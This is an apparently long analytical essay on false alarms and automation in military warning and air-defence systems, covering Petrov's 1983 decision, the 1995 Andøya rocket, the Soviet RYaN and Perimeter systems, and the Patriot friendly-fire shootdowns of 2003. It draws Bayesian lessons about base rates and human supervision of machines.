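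Petrov had no radar confirmation. Soviet radars gave at most about fifteen minutes' warning, so they could not have detected a missile from Montana during the first half of its flight. Shipler (2022) lists the lack of radar detections as one of two things that didn't make sense to Petrov. But Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, write that he decided in less than five minutes, too early for the radars to detect a missile even if one was coming. Soviet planners had intended to fill this gap with over-the-horizon radars, which bounce signals off the upper atmosphere and can detect launches on the other side of the world. According to Podvig, those radars never played a significant role.

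Petrov therefore had to rely on his own knowledge. He knew the system was new and had flaws, and he expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles. He told the Sun Journal that anyone who launched an attack as small as the one the system reported "would have to be completely crazy". Even so, Shipler reports that he put the odds of a false alarm at 50–50.

### What rests on Petrov's word

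Other evidence supports the outline of the story. Tracking data show where the satellites were, and General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence units, disclosed the incident in the 1990s and said that Petrov had acted correctly. Podvig writes that the system "almost generated a serious false alarm", which suggests that the false signal never became a formal warning from the system as a whole. The flashing panel, the odds and Petrov's reasons for his decision come from interviews he gave many years later.

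Accounts disagree even about what Petrov did. Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that he took no action, but Petrov told the Sun Journal that he called his superiors and firmly reported a false alarm. His version is more likely, because Votintsev also remembered receiving the report. Forden and colleagues add that the computers may have sent the warnings to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov's account suggests that its officers were calling him for information. If so, he could not have kept the alarm from them, and his contribution was to tell them that it was false.

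### How close a launch was

NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* credits Petrov with possibly preventing an all-out nuclear war. Bruce Blair called the incident the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. He thought the Soviet leaders expected an attack and would have retaliated if told that one was under way and given a couple of minutes to decide. Relations were bad at the time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe.

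Podvig doubts that a launch was near. He points out that at least three more levels of assessment and decision stood above Petrov's command, and he believes that Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their territory before firing. In *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, Podvig (2003) argues that launch on warning was never the main Soviet plan. He cites the warning system itself, which could not detect submarine launches and had gaps in its radar cover. It could detect a massive attack, and the military apparently believed that enough weapons would survive a small attack to allow retaliation. Soviet planners also expected hours or days of tension before any nuclear war, in which they could ready their forces.

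Podvig has the better case about this particular alarm. Even if Petrov had confirmed it, his superiors would have seen a report of only five missiles, and about ten minutes later the radars would have detected none. But Podvig infers what Soviet leaders would have done from their equipment and doctrine, and nobody tested that inference that night. He himself writes that the short time available makes the procedures for assessing a warning almost automatic. The alarm could also have been dangerous without leading to a launch. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* notes that a move to high alert could escalate a crisis because the other side can interpret it as a willingness to strike. A Soviet alert in the autumn of 1983 might have had this effect even if Moscow soon realised that the warning was false.

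### A different officer, or a larger alarm

Petrov's story shows that an officer under great pressure can resist automation bias. People often also take it as proof that a human in the chain will catch the machine's mistakes, but Petrov had unusually good reasons to distrust the machine. Eleven of the first 31 Oko satellites had destroyed themselves, because each carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground. Cosmos 1456 had destroyed itself only six weeks before the alarm. Petrov was also an engineer, and he later said that his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have reported an attack.

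He may have been unfair to them. If he was right, the officers above him would have received the same satellite data with Serpukhov-15's endorsement, which would have made the warning look stronger without adding any evidence.

The number of missiles probably mattered as much as the officer. If the prior probability of an attack was one in a thousand, an alarm from the hypothetical sensor in the first section meant about a 91% chance of a real attack. Suppose only one real attack in a hundred would begin with as few as five missiles, while false alarms nearly always show a handful. An alarm showing five missiles would then multiply the odds of an attack by 99 instead of 9,900, and the probability would fall to about 9%.

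Five missiles also could not have destroyed the Soviet ability to retaliate, so acting on the alarm required more confidence that it was real. Even if the odds of a real attack were 50–50, Petrov was right to call the alarm false if he thought confirming a false alarm would be at least as bad as missing a real attack of that size.

A false alarm showing hundreds of missiles would have matched what Petrov had learned to expect from an American attack, and waiting would have seemed much more dangerous. He would have had only his distrust of the system and what he called "a funny feeling in my gut" to go on, without the direct sensor data that NORAD's officers had in November 1979. Nothing in the reconstruction of the 1983 alarm limits the count to five launches. Forden and colleagues think the count rose as different clouds began to reflect sunlight, so a wider band of cloud might have produced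 more.

The following year, the Soviet Union put an Oko satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic, where it could watch the same missile fields from another direction. A cloud that reflects sunlight at one satellite is unlikely to do the same to the other, and Forden (2008) gives this as the reason Russia still kept satellites in both kinds of orbit 25 years later. A second viewing angle does not protect against a failure on the ground. In May 2001, a fire at Serpukhov-15 cut contact with all four satellites then working, and Russia had no warning from space for almost four months.

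### The rocket from Andøya

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a rocket from the island of Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the Northern Lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the Russian Foreign Ministry did not pass the notice to the General Staff, and the radar crews knew nothing about it.

Andøya had launched many research rockets before, but this one was a large four-stage Black Brant XII. Its first two stages fell away too low for the Russian radar to detect. According to Forden and colleagues' reconstruction of the flight, the rocket then looked very much like a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile.

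| What the radar could detect | What it was | What it resembled |
|---|---|---|
| An object trailing behind | The burned-out third stage, coasting upwards | A Trident's discarded first stage |
| An object accelerating ahead of it | The fourth stage | A Trident's second stage under power |
| A small piece coming off | The nosecone | A Trident's nosecone |

The radar correctly detected a rising rocket, and its limited measurements of height and speed were accurate. The rocket was flying away from Russia, but its path crossed the route that American ICBMs would take to Moscow. A Trident missile there could have set off nuclear explosions high above the Earth to blind the radars before a larger attack.

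Russia has never released official details of what happened next. Forden and colleagues think that the radar computers probably raised the alarm automatically and that the radar sites then notified commanders in Moscow. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, and officers activated the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear launch. Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point, and then ended the alert. The rocket came down near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch, as planned.

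Unlike Petrov, they had a second sensor that could help. The Oko system was at full strength in January 1995, and its satellites showed that no missiles had left the American silos. An attack to blind Russia's radars made little sense without more missiles following it. The satellites gave less assurance about submarines, and Forden and colleagues write that Russia could not reliably tell whether any Trident missiles were coming from the Atlantic or the Pacific. According to Podvig's later history, two newer satellites already in orbit could detect launches in the Atlantic, but the military had not yet accepted them for service.

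### Whether 1995 was a near-disaster

Some Western analysts concluded that the Russian command system had come close to failing, because a harmless rocket had set off a warning that reached the president in peacetime and after advance notice. Russian experts replied that the system had worked, because the leaders examined the warning and rejected it.

The timing supports the Russian view. A Trident missile from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the radar first detected it, so leaders who watched for about ten minutes had used up most or all of their time to respond. Leaders about to launch would probably not have waited that long. But one calm response to a single rocket, when relations were fairly good, is weak evidence of how they would have behaved in a crisis.

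In 2000 Podvig and his co-authors warned that the risk of war from a false alarm might be greater than ever, because Russia was losing the satellites that had reassured its leaders in 1995. But in 2002 he wrote that a warning error had virtually no chance of leading to a launch. He argued that the Russian military knew how poor the system had become and must have stopped relying on it.

Both arguments have some merit. Officers who distrust their sensors are less likely to act on a false alarm, but they also have less evidence with which to dismiss one. Podvig's later argument also relied on his expectation that the system would stay weak. Russia has since begun replacing Oko with a new generation of satellites. Podvig told Shipler that these appear able to look down and detect missiles against the Earth, although Postol disagrees. If Podvig is right, the new satellites may give Russian leaders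 better evidence that no attack is under way, but those leaders also have more reason to believe an alarm.

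## RYaN and Perimeter, the Soviet systems for predicting and answering an attack

Early-warning satellites can detect missiles only after launch. Through an intelligence programme called RYaN, the Soviet Union also tried to detect an American attack while American leaders were still planning it. Another Soviet system, Perimeter, was built to pass on a launch order if an attack destroyed the Soviet leadership. The threshold for acting described in the first section depends on the prior probability of an attack, which RYaN was meant to measure, and on the harm from missing one, which Perimeter reduced.

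### A score for the balance of power

The name RYaN comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The fullest American account of the system is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the government released in part in 2015. According to the Board, the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, developed a computer model in the mid-1970s to measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power. The KGB told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess that balance without such a model.

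The model's database held more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to the Board's report, as quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. The Board did not learn the individual elements or their weights, and reported only that the elements covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied classified figures on the Soviet budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

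The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of it.

| Soviet score | Meaning, according to the Board |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The reported score in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the Politburo that they could not guarantee the country's security. One claim in the report, whose source is redacted, is that the Soviet Union would then have attacked first within a few weeks, but the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made any plans based on the score.

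Even an accurate score could mislead. The analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so the model measured strength but not intentions. The score could drop from 45 to 40 without any hostile act. If Soviet power stayed the same, a 12.5% rise in American power would be enough, and a few good years for the American economy might have produced that. The analysts were guessing how much a lower score raised the probability of an attack, and there had never been a war between nuclear powers to test the guess against.

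The model's assessment that Soviet forces were vulnerable was probably correct. American simulations that imitated the model suggested that, after a surprise attack, the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war aims required.

### How the reports came to confirm the fear

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the new American administration was preparing for nuclear war. He made looking for signs of an attack the top priority for officers abroad, and this search came to be called RYaN, like the model. The officers' reports were badly misleading, although hardly anyone set out to falsify them.

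RYaN's problems began with its list of warning signs, because KGB headquarters drew it up in the belief that an attack might be coming. A special institute had until November 1981 to prepare the first requirements, and some officers thought the rush had produced poor ones. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, describe the instructions that the KGB's London station received in February 1983, which set seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Officers were to check how much blood the blood banks held and watch the heads of churches and banks. The KGB also asked for reports on the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings in the United States. The full list eventually had 292 signs, some of which concerned the White House car park.

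Most of these things also happen in peacetime, and officers had to report them whether or not they found them alarming. None of the London officers who worked on political reporting for RYaN believed an attack was near, and two complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken, but they still sent what Moscow wanted. The station also had to report every two weeks, even if it had nothing new. A report that officers had found nothing would have been useful evidence that no attack was coming, but the station often missed the deadline, and Moscow praised the reports that contained findings.

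KGB field reports did not usually name their sources, so readers in Moscow could not easily tell how little evidence supported them. In March 1984 the London station sent a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise-missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. It had taken the story from a British newspaper. A junior officer sent a second urgent message after listening to a BBC report. The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because the instructions asked about blood drives.

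Headquarters called the blood-donor report especially interesting and kept asking for more. Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, called the process "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment".

Bayes' rule shows how large the error could become. A blood drive is about as likely whether or not anyone is planning a war, so a report of one should hardly change the odds of an attack. If headquarters instead treats each such report as twice as likely when an attack is coming as when none is, ten reports multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise a prior probability of one in a thousand to about 51%. Reports from several stations would agree because all the officers were working from the same requirements, which makes their agreement a common-cause failure.

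American agencies may have made matters worse. The FBI told the Board that the agencies controlling some double-agent operations had supplied material that could be read as a sign of plans for a pre-emptive attack.

By 1984 the KGB had noticed some of these problems. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records talks between a KGB delegation under General Lev Shapkin and East German foreign intelligence, which Wolf headed. Shapkin warned against being deceived by the number of signs, and wanted to keep only those that an attack would require. The KGB also withheld the list from its field units, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid boilerplate reports. This change was sensible because officers would find it harder to tailor their reports to a list they hadn't seen.

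Shapkin also noted that the catalogue could miss a real attack, not just raise a false alarm. About a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a surprise attack might produce only some of the signs. Still, the catalogue was not absurd, and its watchers had identified the two presidential aircraft equipped for nuclear war. Schaefer and colleagues include the view that the full catalogue makes RYaN look more rational than earlier accounts did.

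### How much RYaN influenced Soviet leaders

The most dangerous moment may have been Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise of 7–11 November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. It used a new format for release messages, and its staff moved to an alternate war headquarters. RYaN's later catalogue listed changed communications and large exercises as signs to watch for. NORAD's computers had presented a simulated attack as real in November 1979, and Able Archer could similarly look to the Soviet side like preparation for war.

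On 8 or 9 November, Moscow sent its stations a telegram about an alert at American bases. Gordievsky wrote that there was no such alert, and that the telegram implied the countdown to a first strike might have begun. According to the Board, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The American officers in charge of the exercise knew of unusual Soviet activity but did not respond to it. The Board considered this the right decision, made on instinct. American intelligence detected no large-scale Soviet preparations for war.

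American analysts concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. They treated Soviet warnings as propaganda. The Board rejected this conclusion, and the CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) also found that the war scare "was for real". A 1995 study based on interviews with former Soviet officials found that American analysts had understated Moscow's fear of a first strike (published in Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*).

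There is good evidence that Soviet leaders were afraid, but it doesn't show that RYaN caused their fear. Andropov ordered the search for signs of an attack because he already expected one. He had other reasons to worry, such as the American Pershing II missiles due in West Germany, which by Soviet calculations would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. The Board could not tell how far the model shaped the Politburo's thinking, but it suspected that a numerical score would appeal to leaders who had nearly all trained as engineers.

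Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) go further in *Out of the Loop*, writing that bias in RYaN's data contributed to the Soviet alert during Able Archer. The pages of the Board's report that they cite for the bias mostly describe events of March 1984, four months after the exercise. The claim may be right, since London officers already worried in 1983 that their alarmist reports were misleading Moscow, but the best-documented examples come too late to support it.

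The timing also makes it less likely that the computer model played a large role. Its lowest reported score dates from 1984, yet in late November that year the Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, agreed to resume arms talks and dropped the demand that American missiles leave Europe first. By early 1985 the KGB reportedly no longer took the threat of a surprise attack seriously, although it kept compiling monthly RYaN reports until April 1989. The programme probably reinforced a fear that Soviet leaders already had.

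That could still have been dangerous. CIA historians have argued that Soviet leaders wanted RYaN's warning mainly so they could strike the new American missile sites first. Leaders who expected an attack would also have been more likely to believe a false alarm from a satellite.

### What Perimeter checks

The Board estimated that no more than three political leaders could order a Soviet nuclear launch in the early 1980s, and thought that the General Secretary might have to act alone if time was very short. Missile crews needed unlocking codes that only the top leadership could release. If an attack killed the leaders before they gave the order, the arsenal "would probably sit by, helpless". Illness could have had the same effect. Three General Secretaries died between November 1982 and March 1985, and Andropov, then General Secretary, was seriously ill during Able Archer.

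Perimeter, which is also known as Dead Hand, was meant to close this gap. Schwartz and Horowitz describe it as semi-automated and give this sequence:

1. Someone turns the system on.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether its communications link to the leadership is still active.
4. If the link is dead, the system assumes that the leaders are too, and transfers launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

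On this account, the machine determines who may fire, and the official in the bunker makes the final decision on whether to fire.

Schwartz and Horowitz took this account from a 2009 article by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, whose sources included Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on the system. Yarynich's testimony is first-hand, but it is one person's recollection of a secret programme. The Board's description of Soviet command does not allow for a system like Perimeter, so either American intelligence did not know about the system in 1990 or the censors removed what it knew.

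### False readings that could satisfy the conditions

The false alarms at NORAD and Serpukhov-15 would not have satisfied Perimeter's conditions, because nothing exploded. A false detection of missiles can affect only the first step, by persuading leaders to turn the system on.

Using three kinds of sensor also gives some protection at the second step. A strong earthquake would register on the seismic sensors without raising the radiation level. A fire in an ammunition depot could produce shaking and a pressure wave, but no radiation. A reactor accident would release radiation and might involve an explosion, though a much weaker one than a warhead's. Natural events and ordinary accidents should rarely pass this step if the system requires signals from all three kinds of sensor, but a depot fire could pass if any two are enough.

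The hardest case is a real nuclear explosion that is not an American attack, such as a Soviet warhead exploding by accident near a command centre. All three sensors would correctly detect a nuclear explosion. The blast might also cut the cables to the leadership, and its electromagnetic pulse could disable electronic equipment. (In 1983 Soviet forces tested their airborne command posts against a simulated pulse for the first time.) The accident would then have met both conditions, and the system could not distinguish it from the start of a war.

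Some invented numbers show how much this overlap matters. Suppose that during a crisis, the sensors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting an explosion when no attack is under way, and the link to the leadership has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000. If one in ten of the misleading reports comes from an event that also cuts the link, the chance of both rises to about 1 in 9,000.

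The official in the bunker is the last check, but probably has little independent evidence. The official can't consult the leadership, as Petrov could call his superiors in 1983, because Perimeter transfers authority only when contact with the leadership has been lost. The official could still wait for more explosions, since an American attack meant to destroy the Soviet leadership and its missiles would almost certainly involve more than one.

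### Waiting out a doubtful warning

The argument for assured retaliation is that it gives leaders less reason to launch on a warning they doubt. If a guaranteed response made missing a real attack no worse than launching on a false alarm, the probability of attack needed to justify a launch would rise from the 9% used in the first section to 50%. An alarm with a 20% chance of being real would then no longer justify a launch. The argument was strongest for a country like the Soviet Union, where few people could give the order and, in the Board's view, bombers and submarines were highly vulnerable.

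Critics can reply that the danger has only moved to the sensors and the communications link. Leaders no longer have to judge a warning correctly in a few minutes, but the engineers need to have foreseen, years earlier, every harmless event that could look like the destruction of the government.

The exchange may have been a good one for the Soviet Union. False reports of missiles turned up repeatedly in the American and Soviet systems, while a nuclear explosion together with a lost communications link should be much rarer. But the benefit depends on leaders trusting the system enough to wait, and there is little evidence of how Soviet leaders would have behaved. The benefit is also smaller for a country whose submarines would survive an attack anyway.

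That is one difficulty with the American version that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in 2019 in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. In Schwartz and Horowitz's summary, Lowther and McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave so little time to respond that a first strike could cripple American command before anyone ordered retaliation. They concluded that the country might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

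If such a system has to respond before the command network is destroyed, it cannot wait for an explosion as Perimeter does, so the proposal would lose the main advantage of the Soviet design. The system would have to act on warning data, and false alarms like those NORAD's officers caught in 1979 and 1980 could set it off.

Zachary Kallenborn and other critics of automated launch warn that such a system could fail. Others fear that it would act too fast for anyone to correct a mistake, or that an intruder could take it over. In war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics, many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system did so. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams think that AI can strengthen nuclear stability, but even they oppose automating launch and want to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person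 must approve an action before the system carries it out.

### Do automated threats work?

A government might also automate its launch system to make its threats more believable. Threatening to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is close to threatening suicide, so the other side may doubt that any leader would carry it out. A computer would launch regardless of the consequences unless someone had programmed it to take them into account. Schwartz and Horowitz compare a leader who hands over the decision to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

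Three British surveys tested the idea. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In the ambiguous version, he does not mention nuclear weapons. In the two explicit versions, he promises to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO has used missiles or strike aircraft. In one of these, Putin keeps the decision himself, and in the other, an AI system launches automatically when Russian early-warning sensors detect the missiles or aircraft. Respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

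In the first survey, in September 2023, 800 members of the public read the ambiguous version and then one of the explicit ones. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. This omission made the automated threat less stark. In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) read all three versions.

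Explicit threats worked better than ambiguous ones in all three surveys. In the first, the share of respondents who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. Automation had a less consistent effect.

| Automated threat compared with one Putin controls | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
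|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |
| Opposition to crossing Putin's line | Higher | No clear difference | Slightly higher |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

The MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, even though they did not think Russia significantly more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The surveys did not test either explanation. The sample was small, and the difference in support was only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale.

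MPs are closer than the general public to the people who would decide, but most of them would not take part in the decision. They also answered without the pressure of a real crisis, and they could take it as given that Russia had switched the system on, which a real government would struggle to establish. The experiments measure only how the target of a threat might react, not whether a leader would give up control of nuclear weapons for a modest advantage in bargaining.

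Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could push the target to give in, but the MPs' estimates make this doubtful. On average, they saw a 39% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line under an automated threat, and a 28% chance of a mistaken launch even if NATO did not. Obeying the threat would therefore have reduced the danger they saw by only about 11 percentage points. As long as the system stayed on, a false radar track could set it off whatever NATO did.

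## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

People have so far caught every false alarm in nuclear warning systems before it led to a launch. They failed to catch errors by the Patriot, an American air-defence system that fires interceptor missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

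### How a battery classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control trailer and several launchers. The radar measures an object's speed, height and path, and software compares them with stored profiles of aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's own signal. The battery also sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with a valid code. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. Because missiles don't reply, the software treats the lack of a reply as evidence of a missile, although an aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either.

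*Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, describes two modes in which a Patriot battery can operate. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, a form of supervised autonomy, it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can still abort an interceptor in flight, but automatic mode gives them few other chances to influence an engagement.

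A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Safeguard was designed to intercept missiles at the edge of space, while the Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. When the Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised against using the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to engage Iraqi Scud missiles too quickly for a person to control each step.

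### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed both crew members. The aircraft was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet.

According to the British inquiry's report, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. An IFF interrogation got no response. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, as their self-defence rules allowed.

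The radar had detected a real object, but the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad. They covered the many types available worldwide, and a jet descending towards its base happened to match. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's IFF transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had found it working before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any interrogation during the flight. The RAF had procedures for aircraft without working IFF, but the crew could not use them because they didn't know about the fault.

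Other information could have saved the aircraft, but the battery did not have it. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry considered it likely that a wider picture of the airspace would have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft. The battery also had no Mode 1 codes loaded, perhaps because of the same poor communications. (If the power failure had silenced the whole transponder, the codes would have made no difference.)

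The American investigation attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British explanation is more useful because some transponders will always fail in a large air campaign, and the other weaknesses made this failure fatal.

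The inquiry also found that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders apparently wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

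On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from the Karbala area in central Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that one of the pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White, had named Patriot missiles among his main worries in his last e-mail home. A Patriot killed him on that flight, and there are two accounts of how it happened.

The official account comes from US Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the unit it was defending. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain how an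 aircraft could be mistaken for a much faster missile.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference had created a false ballistic missile track on the radar, which was not tracking the aircraft. The battalion's tactical director, intending only to prepare, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it approached the missile's expected position and detected White's F/A-18 instead.

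Hawley's version explains the gap in the official summary, and the two accounts can be reconciled. An order to ready the launchers had the same effect as an order to fire, so investigators could easily have recorded it as one. However, the task force that later reviewed the Patriot's performance warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

On either account, the second battery's report was weak confirmation. Any interference that reached both Patriot radars, or a flaw in their common software, would have caused the same error in both, a common-cause failure. In 1979, by contrast, NORAD's officers checked a false attack warning against satellites and radars that were working normally.

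An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board judged the evidence with hindsight and the crews had followed their training. Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted, although its investigation found violations of launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

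In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy air-defence system. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter first.

### Two errors among 41,000 flights

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Crews did not engage six others because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

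Two of the eleven targets that Patriots engaged were friendly aircraft, or nearly one in five. The error rate is far lower when measured against the number of chances for error. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot batteries. If every battery could have observed every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friend for an enemy, and two shootdowns would be less than one error per million.

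This is the base-rate problem from the first section. The task force put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1, so software that mistook one flight in 4,000 for a missile would have reported about as many false missiles as real ones. The Patriot was not an unusually bad machine, but it and its firing doctrine were suited to heavy missile attacks, and the crews were using them in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

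The task force identified three shortfalls:

- **Identification.** Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft.
- **Networks.** Air-defence systems did not reliably share or match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.
- **Operation.** The operating procedure was largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust the software. The task force wanted operators to have more control, which would need new displays, software and training.

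The Army is connecting Patriots to IBCS, a network that lets any launcher use data from any radar on it. Portal Obronny's *Pierwsza operacyjna bateria Patriot z IBCS w US Army* reports that an American battery in South Korea was the first operational one certified on the network. Better connections would have helped the isolated battery that shot down the Tornado, but they would have done less for White, because the units involved in his death were already exchanging reports and reinforced one another's mistake. A network helps most when it adds independent evidence, such as data from a different kind of radar or the list of aircraft due to return.

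### Why supervision is hard

Hawley argues that supervising a reliable machine is harder than operating it. An operator who makes each decision stays familiar with the situation, while a supervisor may watch for hours without incident and then have to notice a problem, understand it and intervene within a minute. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Supervisors become less watchful when the machine has worked well for a long time, and without practice they gradually lose the skills needed to take over.

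Automation can require more training, because a supervisor must understand both the air battle and how the software works. After 1991, however, the Army cut training and used less experienced crews. Hawley thinks an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automatic, regardless of the rules on human control. He had warned about these problems in a 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

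The two shootdowns only partly support this argument. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were alert. They saw the track, followed the rules and, according to the British inquiry, were fully trained, but they trusted a wrong label and lacked the information to question it. In the other shootdown, the tactical director was also paying attention but misunderstood what his order would do. These cases are better evidence about trust, training and confusing controls than about the limits of human vigilance.

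People can also make this mistake without an automatic mode. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea, hitting one and missing the other. In a report quoted in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators concluded that the ship's captain had "low situational awareness". They found no contributing mechanical failure and blamed the decision to fire, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group, and its crew did not properly understand that night's flight plan, problems that giving people more control would not have fixed.

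The Army changed its training after 2003, adding incidents like those in Iraq and teaching operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were still too short, that soldiers moved on before becoming expert, and that similar errors still occurred in tests. He also blamed a development process that leaves most testing until the design is nearly impossible to change. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a similar case for certifying weapons before the military buys them. Earlier testing would help, but some of the problems in 2003, such as missing codes and overly broad criteria, were easier to correct.

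### The case for speed

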